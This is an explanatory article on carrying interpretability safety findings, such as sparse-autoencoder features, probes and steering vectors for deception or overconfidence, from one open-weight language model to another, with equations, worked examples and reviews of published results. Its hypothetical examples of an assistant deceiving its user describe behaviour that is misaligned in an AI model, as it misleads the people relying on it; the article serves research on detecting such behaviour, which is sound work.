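# Transferring safety findings between open-weight models by matching their internal features

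## What features are and what it means to carry a finding from one model to another

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers and computes on them until it outputs the next piece of text. Interpretability research tries to find out what those numbers represent. In safety work, researchers search one model's internals for a signal that rises when the model does something worrying, such as deceiving a user or being highly confident in wrong answers. Transferring the finding means showing, without repeating the whole investigation, that another model has an equivalent signal and that what the researchers learned about the original signal also holds for the equivalent one.

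Suppose a team has studied model A and found a feature that becomes more active when A states 95 percent confidence in a wrong answer. A company is about to deploy model B and wants to know whether B has the same feature. Starting from scratch means collecting and grading B's answers to many questions, searching B's internals for something that distinguishes the overconfident answers from the rest, and testing whatever it finds. If B has an equivalent feature, the company may be able to skip much of that work. How much it can skip depends on what "equivalent" means, and people use the word in several ways.

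### Activations, directions and dictionaries

A model cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it keeps a vector called the residual stream. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it. The vector's values at a given token and layer are the model's activations, and the number of values in the vector is the model's width. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, for example, has a width of 4,096 and 36 layers, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026).

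A single coordinate of that vector rarely stands for a single idea. The usual explanation, which He, Shu and colleagues (2024) give in *Llama Scope*, is the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, each as a direction in the space of activations, and that only a few are active at any moment. A direction is a list of weights, one per coordinate. Multiplying the activations by the weights and summing gives one number, which measures how strongly the concept is present. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, think it unlikely that every feature is a direction, but they see good evidence for the weaker claim that many are. Transfer work relies on the weaker claim, so if no single direction represents a behaviour, there may be nothing to transfer.

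To find directions without knowing in advance what to look for, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds activations from a few entries in a large dictionary. In the notation of Chen and colleagues:

$$f = \sigma(xW_e + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = fW_d + b_d$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, which has $d$ entries, and $f$ is the vector of feature activations, which has many more. The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero and, in some designs, also sets all but the $k$ largest values to zero. Training pushes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ while keeping few features active. The *Qwen-Scope* dictionary for Qwen3-8B has about 64,000 features, of which only 50 or 100 may be active at a time.

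Every feature in the dictionary has two directions. Its column in the encoder matrix $W_e$ is the detection direction, which determines whether the feature fires on a given activation and how strongly. Its row in the decoder matrix $W_d$ is the representation direction, which the SAE adds to the reconstruction when the feature fires. The two can differ because He and colleagues initialize them as copies and then let training change them independently. When transferring a finding, one can therefore compare features by the texts on which they fire or by their representation directions, and the two comparisons can give different results.

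SAE features come without names. *Qwen-Scope* describes two ways to find out what they represent. Researchers can assemble texts that show a property and texts that do not, average each feature's activation over each set, and keep the features with the largest difference between the two averages. Or they can collect the passages that activate a feature most strongly and ask another language model to describe what the passages have in common.

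The dictionary is also incomplete. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained separate SAEs on four models of about one billion parameters, and the reconstructions captured between 81 and 87 percent of the variance in the activations. The dictionary has no entries for whatever is in the remainder, so failing to find a feature in B's dictionary is weak evidence that B lacks the concept.

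### Probes and steering vectors

Researchers can fit a probe without a dictionary. They record the model's activations $x$ on labelled examples, such as overconfident and well-judged answers, and fit weights $w$ and a constant $c$ so that $x \cdot w + c$ is positive for one class and negative for the other. If the probe works on examples it was not fitted to, the activations contain information that distinguishes the classes, though the model may not use it.

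Steering is the test for use. The simplest steering vector is a difference of class means: the average activation over examples with the property, minus the average over examples without it. Researchers then add a multiple of this vector to the hidden state $h$ while the model is generating text:

$$v = \bar{x}_{+} - \bar{x}_{-}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ should strengthen the behaviour and a negative one should weaken it. Chen and colleagues build vectors for response language this way, subtracting the mean activation on English tokens from the mean on tokens of the target language. An SAE feature's decoder direction can also be used as $v$. *Qwen-Scope* demonstrates this with a Qwen3 model that mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The team ranked the features active on that response and suppressed a strongly active one for Chinese text, after which the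 mixing stopped. This is a single case chosen to illustrate the method, but a safety finding would ideally have the same form, with a feature whose activation rises with the unwanted behaviour and whose suppression reduces that behaviour.

### Why the same coordinate means different things in two models

None of these directions can be copied into another model. Often the vectors do not even have the same number of dimensions. Qwen3-8B has a width of 4,096 and Qwen3.5-27B has a width of 5,120, so a direction from the smaller model is not a valid direction in the larger one.

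Matching coordinates by number doesn't work well even when models have the same width. Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3-30B-A3B all have a width of 2,048, so coordinate 700 exists in all three, but nothing in training ties it to the same concept. Training scores a model on its predictions, and one could in principle rotate the whole space of activations, adjust the weights to compensate, and get the same predictions from entirely different coordinates. The three models also have 28, 24 and 48 layers respectively, so layer 20 is late in the first two and early-to-middle in the third. To match layers, Chen and colleagues pair a given layer in one model with the layer in the other whose activations correlate with it best.

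Tokenizers also differ. A word that is one token for A may be three for B, so the twelfth token can fall at different places in the same sentence. Activation scales differ too, and Ognev and colleagues had to normalise them to keep the model with the largest activations from dominating the choice of features. An entry's number in a dictionary is arbitrary. The same paper cites earlier findings that separately trained SAEs learn mostly different features even when only the random seed differs.

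Researchers therefore need evidence that features in two models are equivalent. They can correlate the firing of features found separately in each model, fit a map from one model's activations to the other's, or train a shared dictionary on several models at once.

The main reason to expect B to have a counterpart is that models may converge. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks trained on different data, and even on different media, are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. Its evidence was that stronger language models agree better with vision models about which items in a set are nearest neighbours. Later papers dispute the extent of this convergence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models get higher similarity scores by chance alone, and that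 after correction the convergence of overall geometry largely disappears while agreement on neighbours survives. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the pool of candidate neighbours from 1,024 to 15 million, and text-image agreement fell from 0.135 to 0.008. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied to Gröger's group that convergence in which items are related extends beyond local neighbourhoods, although exact distances converge much less. Most of this dispute concerns images and text. Agreement between language models is much higher. Koepke and colleagues report cross-family correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 in how six language models order similar image captions. That is encouraging for transfer, though a result for captions may not hold for concepts such as deception. *Convergence Without Understanding*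 (2026) is less encouraging. It places the convergence mainly in the processing of input, and on its similarity measure untrained models score higher (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), which suggests that some of the similarity comes from shared architecture rather than learning.

### Four claims about a matched feature

Say that someone has now matched the overconfidence feature in A with a feature in B. The match could mean any of the following, roughly in order of strength:

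- Same firing: the two features are active on the same texts.
- Same behaviour: B's feature separates B's own overconfident answers from B's other answers, as A's feature does for A.
- Same effect: turning the feature up or down changes stated confidence in B in the way it does in A.
- Same threshold: a cutoff chosen on A produces the same rates of false alarms and misses on B.

Evidence for one of these does not establish the next. The gap between firing and behaviour is easy to overlook because it does not exist for many concepts. A feature that fires on French text tracks French text in any model. Overconfidence is different because it depends on what the particular model gets right. Suppose A's feature fires on questions about medieval chronology, which A often answers confidently but wrongly, and B's feature fires on the same questions. If B answers them correctly, the firing matches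 perfectly, but B's feature does not track overconfidence in B. Testing whether a feature tracks overconfidence in B therefore requires labels based on B's answers.

Ognev and colleagues measured the gap between what a feature tracks and what effect it has. They gave each feature in their shared dictionary a written description and scored it separately in four models. Scores for how clearly the description picks out the texts on which the feature fires correlated at 0.93 across pairs of models, but scores for whether manipulating the feature produces the described concept correlated at only 0.37. Two further scores, for how far a feature reflects the model's input and how far it shapes the output, correlated at 0.52 and 0.48. Some features pushed all four models towards the same concept when steered, but features that merely detect particular tokens never steered any of the models.

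The same thing can happen between closely related models. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a preliminary note by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues from Anthropic's interpretability team, compared a base model with its fine-tuned version using a single dictionary. Most shared features had nearly the same decoder direction in both models, but some had unrelated or even opposed directions. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues interpret these as the same features used differently, but warn that showing that such features reflect how the models actually compute remains a challenge.

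A threshold is the part of a finding most likely to fail when carried from one model to another. Suppose B's feature always activates exactly three times as strongly as A's. The two features are then perfectly correlated and rank any set of texts identically, but a cutoff of 2 that worked well in A will, in B, flag every text that scores above about 0.67 in A. Rescaling B's activations using ordinary text fixes this. It does not help if the activations on overconfident and well-judged answers overlap more in B than in A, and, again, finding that out requires labelled answers from B.

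The order is rough because different uses depend on different claims. A company that wants an alarm needs the behaviour and the threshold to carry over, but not the effect. A company that wants to suppress overconfidence by steering mainly needs the effect to carry over.

### Open weights and public dictionaries

All of this requires open weights, parameters that anyone can download and run. Checking whether a feature fires, probing, and using activation maps all require reading the vector $x$, and steering requires overwriting it during the computation. A commercial interface typically returns only text and at most some token probabilities. Developers can do this work on their own closed models, and He and colleagues list SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Outsiders cannot match features against a model whose activations stay on the developer's servers.

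Much of the resource-intensive work for open-weight models is already public. Google DeepMind (2024) released the first Gemma Scope, with hundreds of SAEs for two Gemma 2 models, on 31 July 2024. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announced its successor, which took about 110 petabytes of stored data and over a trillion trained parameters, far more than most safety teams could manage for each new model. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) offers a browser demonstration of safety-relevant features in the largest chat model the successor covers.

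| Collection | Published | Models | Coverage | Base or chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope, from He and colleagues | October 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B | 256 SAEs over all 32 layers | Base |
| Gemma Scope 2, from Google DeepMind | 19 December 2025 | All Gemma 3 sizes, 270M to 27B | Every layer | Both |
| *Qwen-Scope* | May 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Every layer | Base, except Qwen3.5-27B |

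The last column matters for safety findings because overconfidence and deception are mostly of interest in chat models. Two of the three collections mainly cover base models, which have not yet been trained to be assistants. Only the Gemma collection pairs each base-model SAE with a version fine-tuned for the chat model, as Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* explains.

The collections also differ in their training data, dictionary sizes and rules for how many features may be active. The Qwen team trained on its own unpublished pretraining data, while He and colleagues used a public corpus. If a feature in a Llama dictionary has no match in a Qwen dictionary, the cause may therefore be a difference between the dictionaries or between the models.

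## Pairing features found separately in two models

The easiest way to look for a counterpart is to use existing dictionaries. If separate teams have published SAEs for models A and B, a researcher can run both models on the same text and look for features that fire in the same places. A good match supports only the weakest of the four claims, same firing, and does not show whether B's feature tracks B's own behaviour.

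### The procedure

Both models process the same text, usually ordinary web pages, and each model's SAE converts the activations at every token into feature activations. Each feature then has a column of numbers, one per token, nearly all of them zero.

Two columns can be compared only if their rows line up, which they do when the models share a tokenizer. Otherwise the researcher needs a larger shared unit, such as the word. Suppose "overconfident" is one token in model A, where the feature has a value of 4, and three tokens in model B, where the candidate has values of 0, 1 and 5. Taking the highest value in each word gives 4 for A and 5 for B. Averaging gives 4 and 2, so the choice of rule affects the result.

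Much of the published work compares only models that share a tokenizer. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) did this, as did later studies of Pythia, Mamba and Gemma models. There is therefore less evidence to support a match between a Llama model and a Qwen model, which use different tokenizers.

The next step is to compute the Pearson correlation between a column $a$ from A and a column $b$ from B:

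$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}}$$

Here is a small example with six tokens.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Feature B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Both columns average 1.5. The products of the deviations sum to 22.5, and the squared deviations sum to 21.5 for A and 27.5 for B, so $r = 22.5/\sqrt{21.5 \times 27.5} \approx 0.93$. The features respond differently to tokens 2 and 6, but both fire most strongly on token 5, which contributes 15.75 of the 22.5. Ognev and colleagues keep tokens where only one of the two features fires, because dropping them would hide a real difference between the features.

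The researcher repeats this for every candidate in B and then chooses partners. The simplest rule gives each feature in A the feature in B with which it correlates best, even if another feature already has that partner. The alternative is a one-to-one assignment. Suppose A has two features and B has two, with these correlations:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

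The best-partner rule pairs both A1 and A2 with B1. A greedy one-to-one method takes the highest correlation first, so it pairs A1 with B1 and leaves A2 with B2, at a correlation of 0.10. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total correlation, which here pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, so A1 no longer has its best partner. Someone transferring a single safety feature will usually want the best-partner rule, followed by a search in the other direction to check whether the original feature is also the best partner for B's feature.

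In practice the rules often agree. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) matched features between SAEs for the same model. The matches from the best-partner rule and the Hungarian algorithm overlapped by 98 percent.

### Why a high correlation can mislead

With tens of thousands of candidates, the best match will have a high correlation by chance. In the six-token example, any feature in B that fires only on token 5 correlates with A at 0.83, whatever it represents. If B's SAE allows 50 active features per token, there could be dozens of these. Chance matches are less common in longer texts, but they still occur.

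Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, measured how strongly features from two models can correlate by chance. They compared Pythia-160M, a small transformer, with Mamba-130M, a model of similar size that has no attention layers. For each Pythia feature, they searched 24,576 features in each of Mamba's 24 layers, or about 590,000 candidates. They then repeated the search against a random SAE with the same feature count and sparsity. Over a million tokens, they estimated that the average best correlation with the random SAE had less than a 1 percent chance of exceeding 0.196. A correlation of 0.2 for the best candidate is therefore unremarkable, although it would be impressive for two features chosen in advance.

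Comparing the chosen pairs with randomly shuffled ones does not correct for this. Shuffled pairs are not selected by searching for the best match, so their correlations are near zero and almost any chosen pair looks good by comparison.

Correlation can also mislead when a behaviour is rare, as are most of the behaviours safety researchers care about. Suppose A's feature fires at strength 1 on 1,000 tokens out of a million, all of them in crime stories and news about fraud, and also on 10 tokens where an assistant deceives its user. B's feature fires on the same 1,000 tokens but on none of the 10 deceptive ones, yet the correlation is 0.995. The opposite error is also possible. If two features both fire on all 10 deceptive tokens but each also fires on a different 1,000 tokens of other text, the correlation is about 0.01, and the search will miss the right match.

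A researcher can reduce both errors by adding many examples of the behaviour to the text and computing a separate correlation on those examples. Ordinary web text is fine for matching a feature for French, but it is a weak test of a match for deception.

### How well features match across models

Wang and colleagues paired each Pythia feature with its most correlated feature in Mamba and found an average correlation of 0.681, far above the random baseline. More than a quarter of the features had a correlation above 0.95 with their partner. Individual neurons averaged only 0.291, which supports comparing SAE features rather than neurons.

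Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how complex each feature was and found that simple features matched best. This pattern matters for safety findings, but the average doesn't show it. Pairs with a correlation close to 1 mostly fire on single tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a suffix. More complex features typically correlate between 0.3 and 0.8 even when both members of the pair fire on the same theme, because each model responds more strongly to different instances of it. For example, two features for the phrase "more or less" correlate at 0.83, while two features for books and other works correlate at only 0.36. Below about 0.2, most features had no clear interpretation.

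A feature for deception or overconfidence is likely to be relatively complex. A cutoff of 0.7 could therefore reject its true counterpart, but a lower cutoff lets in more false ones. Similarly, Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature as specific to one architecture, because a low correlation might only mean that the feature was abstract.

Lan and colleagues asked a broader question about whether matched features have the same arrangement in both models. They compared pairs of models including Pythia-70m with Pythia-160m, Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B, and Llama 3-8B-Instruct with Llama 3.1-8B. They matched each feature to its best partner, using 30,000 tokens of web text for Pythia and 22,500 for Gemma. They then dropped pairs that fired mainly on punctuation, spaces or padding, had no keyword in common among their five strongest tokens, or had a correlation below 0.1. They also dropped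 cases where several features had the same partner. Typically about 20 percent of pairs remained, but for the Llama models 7 percent did.

They used the decoder directions to compute two similarity scores for the remaining feature pairs. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) reduces each model's set of directions to its main axes of variation, finds the linear combinations that correlate best between the two sets, and averages those correlations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distance between every two features within each model and measures how well the two lists agree in rank. Rotating one model's activation space changes neither score, so the models don't need a common coordinate system.

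For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70 and RSA was 0.195. With randomly shuffled pairs, the scores were 0.009 and 0.0004, so the pairing clearly captures real structure. But the SVCCA score covers only the minority of pairs that passed filters favouring agreement, so it does not mean that 70 percent of features have a counterpart. The low RSA means that distances between features agree only weakly. The scores are also a poor measure of how well individual features match. Lan and colleagues note that a set of pairs with an average activation correlation of 0.6 can have an SVCCA of just 0.03.

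Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Convergence*, applied the same approach to Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. With greedy one-to-one matching, SVCCA peaked at 0.73, between layer 14 of the 2B model and layer 19 of the 9B model. Allowing several features to share a partner lowered the peak to 0.69. RSA never rose above 0.22. Son and colleagues conclude that practitioners can build interpretability tools on the 2B model and deploy them unchanged on the 9B model. The similarity scores don't support that, because they measure how a large group of features is arranged, while a tool such as a deception probe depends on one or a few directions and a threshold.

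Both studies also scored groups of features for particular concepts, and the results varied a lot. Lan and colleagues found an SVCCA of 0.83 between the two Pythia models for features related to emotion words. Features for countries scored 0.39 between Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, which was not significantly better than the 0.17 for shuffled pairs. When Son and colleagues combined country and people features, the score was 0.03, lower than the 0.13 for shuffled pairs. The researchers chose these groups using keyword lists. Deception has no comparable list, so it is hard to say which of these results deception features would resemble.

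Matching features tend to occur at similar relative depths. A feature in layer $l$ of the 12-layer Pythia model usually has its best match near layer $2l$ of the 24-layer Mamba model, and both Lan's and Son's groups found the highest similarity between middle layers. A researcher who finds a deception feature halfway through model A can therefore start looking for its match halfway through model B.

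### Two dictionaries for the same model

All of these comparisons assume that an SAE gives a reasonably stable list of a model's features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2026, first circulated in January 2025), Paulo and Belrose tested that assumption and found that it often fails. They trained SAEs on the same model with the same data in the same order, and changed only the random seed that sets the SAE's initial weights.

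Since both SAEs describe the same activation space, Paulo and Belrose could compare feature directions without using firing patterns. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. They ran the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

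By this definition, two SAEs with about 32,000 features each for a layer of Pythia-160M shared 42 percent of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE, the figure was 30 percent. Even with nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. A blog post from EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, reports a higher overlap of about 53 percent for two SAEs.

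Some unmatched features are meaningful. One feature in the first Pythia SAE fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Another language model could use that description to predict where the feature fires with 87 percent accuracy, yet its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. If a safety feature also lacked a close match, a search for it in the second SAE would fail even though both SAEs were trained on the same model.

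Gerasimov and colleagues report a more favourable result. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with about 16,000 features each, and estimated how often each feature has a similar counterpart under a different seed. The average was about 75 percent. Their test is easier to pass because it compares only decoder directions and requires a similarity of 0.7. Their dictionaries are also smaller, and Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow.

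The type of SAE also makes a large difference. Here are some of the results that Gerasimov and colleagues report for GPT-2:

| Rule for which features are active | Active per token | Variance explained | Features that reappear in at most 5% of runs | Features that reappear in at least 95% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total activity (ReLU) | 62 | 83% | 0.3% | 81% |
| Learned threshold for each feature (JumpReLU) | 58 | 88% | 3.4% | 62% |
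| Fixed number of features (top-k) | 64 | 89% | 9.8% | 52% |

The most reproducible type of dictionary reconstructs the activations least well. More training reduces the share of top-k features that almost never reappear, but that share levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens. The Qwen-Scope dictionaries fix the number of active features, so they are the least reproducible type in the table.

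In the GPT-2 experiments, unstable features more often responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, while stable ones more often represented phrases and broader meanings. Removing the unstable features did little damage to the model's predictions. Unstable features also tend to lie in a subspace that recurs from seed to seed, although the individual directions within it do not. If a safety feature is unstable, it may therefore be better to match a small group of directions than to look for a single matching feature.

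Seed dependence limits any claim of one-to-one equivalence between models. If a second dictionary for A recovers less than half of the features in the first, a dictionary for B cannot be expected to recover all of them, even if B represents exactly the same concepts as A. Wang and colleagues' comparison shows how large the effect is. They repeated their search for Pythia features in two easier settings, and the average best correlations were:

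- 0.806 in a new SAE for the same Pythia model
- 0.725 in another Pythia model trained from a different seed
- 0.681 in Mamba

Retraining only the SAE lowers the average score by 0.194 from a perfect score. Retraining the language model as well lowers it by a further 0.081, and changing the architecture lowers it by only 0.044 more. Most of the mismatch in this experiment comes from the SAEs, even though Wang and colleagues used ReLU SAEs, the more reproducible type.

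Before looking for a safety feature in B, a researcher can train a few more SAEs on A and check whether the feature reappears. If it does not, it is a poor candidate for a one-to-one match in B.

Shared random seeds can also make dictionaries look more consistent than they are. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They think this probably explains an earlier positive result on matching features between adjacent layers of Gemma 2. The shared seed could also make features appear to match better than they do between a Gemma base model and its chat version, which have the same width. The 2B and 9B models have different widths, so a common seed would not give their SAEs the same starting directions.

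Even within one model, similar directions do not guarantee similar effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study of the vision model DINOv2, recommends reporting both how many matched pairs have high decoder similarity and how many pass a test on the model's output. The share that passed the output test rose from layer 6 to layer 11, though this may not hold for language models.

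### When one feature becomes several

Sometimes model B has the concept, but its dictionary divides it into different features. A small dictionary may have one feature for deception where a larger one has separate features for lies in fiction, financial fraud and evasive answers from an assistant. Researchers call this feature splitting.

Splitting a feature lowers its correlations. Suppose A's feature fires with equal strength on a small set of tokens, and B has several features that divide those tokens among them without overlap. Each of B's features then correlates with A's at about $\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is its share of those tokens. If 80 percent of the tokens come from fiction and 1 percent from an assistant's evasive answers, the fiction feature correlates at about 0.89 and the evasive-answer feature at about 0.10. The best-partner rule picks the fiction feature, even though the finding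 to be transferred concerns the assistant.

In this idealised case, adding the pieces together would recover A's feature exactly. With real features, a researcher can fit A's column as a weighted sum of several columns from B. With tens of thousands of columns available, some combination will always fit well by chance, so the researcher needs to check the fit on text not used to choose the weights. Even a good fit does not show which of the pieces are active when B itself deceives someone.

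One-to-one matching handles splitting badly because it pairs A's feature with only one of the pieces and leaves the others unmatched or matches them with unrelated features. The filter that Lan and colleagues used has a similar effect in the other direction, since it discards pairs in which several narrow features in one model match the same broad feature in the other. Filtering raised most of their similarity scores slightly, but it raised the score for one pair of Pythia layers from 0.03 to 0.35. Discarding these pairs is reasonable for measuring overall similarity, but anyone looking for a particular safety feature should inspect them too.

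A related problem is absorption, where a specific feature fires in place of a general one on some inputs. In an example from Paulo and Belrose, a feature for words that start with L may not fire on "lion" because a separate feature for that word fires instead. A general deception feature could have similar gaps. However, absorption probably isn't the main reason dictionaries differ between seeds. Paulo and Belrose point out that longer training increases both absorption and the overlap between seeds.

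### Matching by written label

Many public dictionaries come with a short written description of each feature. One could search model B's descriptions for "deception" or "unwarranted confidence" and take the closest result. This works even if the two models use different tokenizers, and it doesn't require running either model again.

But labels are rough summaries, so two features can share a label such as "dishonesty" while one fires on the word "lie" and the other on accounts of fraud. Paulo and Belrose tested their labels by giving a language model each label together with passages that did and did not activate the feature. The average score was 0.72, where guessing would give 0.5. Lan and colleagues tried pairing features by meaning alone, which worked well in some cases but not consistently.

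A convincing label does not show that the model has learned anything. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the features reappeared under different seeds, but their labels could still score highly. Text contains patterns, such as repeated words, that an SAE can pick up from an untrained network.

Labels are most useful for drawing up a shortlist. A search might return thirty features in B whose labels mention lying or misleading someone. Correlating only those thirty with A's feature, on text that contains plenty of deception, leaves far fewer opportunities for a coincidental match than searching B's whole dictionary. However, it will miss any counterpart whose label uses different words.

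## Mapping one model's activations onto another's

Pairing features requires a dictionary for each model, and B's dictionary may not contain the feature that matters. The alternative is to fit an activation map, a function that predicts one model's activations on a text from the other's. Fitting the map requires only ordinary, unlabeled text. A researcher can then use A's probes, steering vectors or whole SAE on B without training a dictionary for B.

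### Models that differ only in their random seed

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested the simplest case with nine versions of Pythia-70m, each trained from a different random seed. All nine have a width of 512, so an SAE trained on one version accepts activations from any other. Reusing the SAE this way failed, and in the middle and later layers its reconstructions were worse than always predicting the average activation.

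McCann then rotated the activations before passing them to the SAE, choosing the rotation that best lined up the two versions:

$$R = \arg\min_{O^\top O = I} \lVert A_N O - A_0 \rVert_F$$

The rows of $A_0$ are activations from the version on which the SAE was trained, and the rows of $A_N$ are another version's activations on the same tokens. Both have their averages subtracted. The norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The constraint limits $O$ to rotations and reflections, which preserve lengths and angles. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. If $USV^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $A_N^\top A_0$, then $R = UV^\top$. After the rotation, the SAE explained 85 to 99 percent of the variance without retraining.

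The rotation is about as far from the identity as a random one. For any $d \times d$ orthogonal matrix $R$, $\lVert R - I \rVert_F^2 = 2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R)$. The diagonal entries of a random rotation sum to nearly zero, so its distance from the identity is close to $\sqrt{2d}$, which is 32 at a width of 512. McCann measured an average of 31.99, so matching coordinates by index fails even between models that differ only in their random seed.

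The evidence that individual features match is much weaker. The rotation raised the average correlation between a feature's activations in the two versions from almost zero to only 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer. Good reconstruction does not guarantee that individual features match. In a companion experiment on a tiny model that checks brackets, McCann fed an SAE random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and the SAE's reconstruction still explained 94 to 98 percent of the variance. Restoring the reconstruction score may therefore show little more than that the two sets of activations now have the same overall shape.

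Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. The decoder directions of SAEs trained separately for different seeds had an average best cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 before any rotation. At a width of 512, unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, and the best match among several thousand should be below 0.2. Possibly the SAEs started from the same random weights and moved little during training, much as Paulo and Belrose suspected for Gemma Scope. If so, the similarity comes from the starting weights rather than the models.

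McCann also took three steering vectors from one version and added them, unrotated, to the others. They changed the output probabilities of those versions 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the version they came from. McCann calls this inverted transfer, but KL divergence measures only the size of the change, so the result shows that the unrotated vectors are disruptive without establishing whether they reverse the behaviour. Rotating the vectors first ought to help, but McCann lists this only as a prediction in *Features of SAEs are universal*, a blog post about the same work.

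A model's activation coordinates also change during training. An SAE fitted at one checkpoint of a Pythia-70m training run failed at another. A rotation raised the explained variance to 73 percent, compared with 91 percent at the original checkpoint. This result comes from a single pair of checkpoints at very different stages of training, but it suggests that a map fitted for one release of a model may need refitting for the next.

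### Stitching models of different sizes

A rotation cannot connect models of different widths. Chen and colleagues instead fit two affine maps, each a matrix multiplication plus a constant. One goes up from the smaller model A to the larger model B, and the other goes down:

$$T_\uparrow(h_A) = h_A P_\uparrow + b_\uparrow, \qquad T_\downarrow(h_B) = h_B P_\downarrow + b_\downarrow$$

They train both maps together on the activations $h_A$ and $h_B$ of the two models for the same token. With each squared error averaged over coordinates, the loss is:

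$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert T_\uparrow(h_A) - h_B \rVert^2 + \lVert T_\downarrow(h_B) - h_A \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(h_A)) - h_A \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(h_B)) - h_B \rVert^2$$

The terms without $\alpha$ reward accurate predictions, while those with $\alpha$ penalise the maps for failing to undo each other. Chen and colleagues found that this penalty makes the maps more faithful. Training takes little compute because it doesn't run the rest of either model or adjust either model's weights.

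The maps turn an SAE for A into an SAE for B. Take an activation $h_B$, map it down to A, and apply A's encoder:

$$f = \sigma\big((h_B P_\downarrow + b_\downarrow) W_e + b_e\big) = \sigma\big(h_B (P_\downarrow W_e) + (b_\downarrow W_e + b_e)\big)$$

Then apply A's decoder and map the result back up to B:

$$\hat h_B = (f W_d + b_d) P_\uparrow + b_\uparrow = f (W_d P_\uparrow) + (b_d P_\uparrow + b_\uparrow)$$

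Each right-hand side has the form of an ordinary SAE layer, so the whole chain is a single SAE for B with these parameters:

$$W_e' = P_\downarrow W_e, \quad b_e' = b_\downarrow W_e + b_e, \quad W_d' = W_d P_\uparrow, \quad b_d' = b_d P_\uparrow + b_\uparrow$$

Every feature keeps its number, so its label from A can serve as a first guess about what it represents in B.

Detection directions, including probes, pass through the down map, and representation directions, including steering vectors, pass through the up map. A probe with weights $w$ and constant $c$ becomes $P_\downarrow w$ with constant $b_\downarrow w + c$, while a steering vector $v$ becomes $vP_\uparrow$. If B's activations were always exactly twice A's, for example, a steering vector would have to double to have the same relative effect, but a probe's weights would have to halve to give the same score. The mapped steering vector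 has no added constant because it is a difference between two average activations, so $b_\uparrow$ cancels.

### How much the maps lose

To test the maps, Chen and colleagues ran the early layers of one model, mapped the activations, and fed them into the later layers of the other model. They then measured the next-token loss, where lower is better.

| Smaller model A and larger model B | A alone | B alone | Start in A, finish in B | Start in B, finish in A | B's activations mapped to A and back |
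|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 2.81 |
| Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.66 |

Mapping Gemma-2-2B's activations into Gemma-2-9B gives a loss of 3.28, compared with 2.36 for the 9B model alone, so the probability of the correct next token falls by a factor of about 2.5 on average. Chen and colleagues say that the smaller model is the bottleneck. That fits GPT-2, where the combined model does almost exactly as well as the small one. But in the Gemma and Pythia pairs, the combined model does worse than either model alone, so the map itself must lose something that the later layers need.

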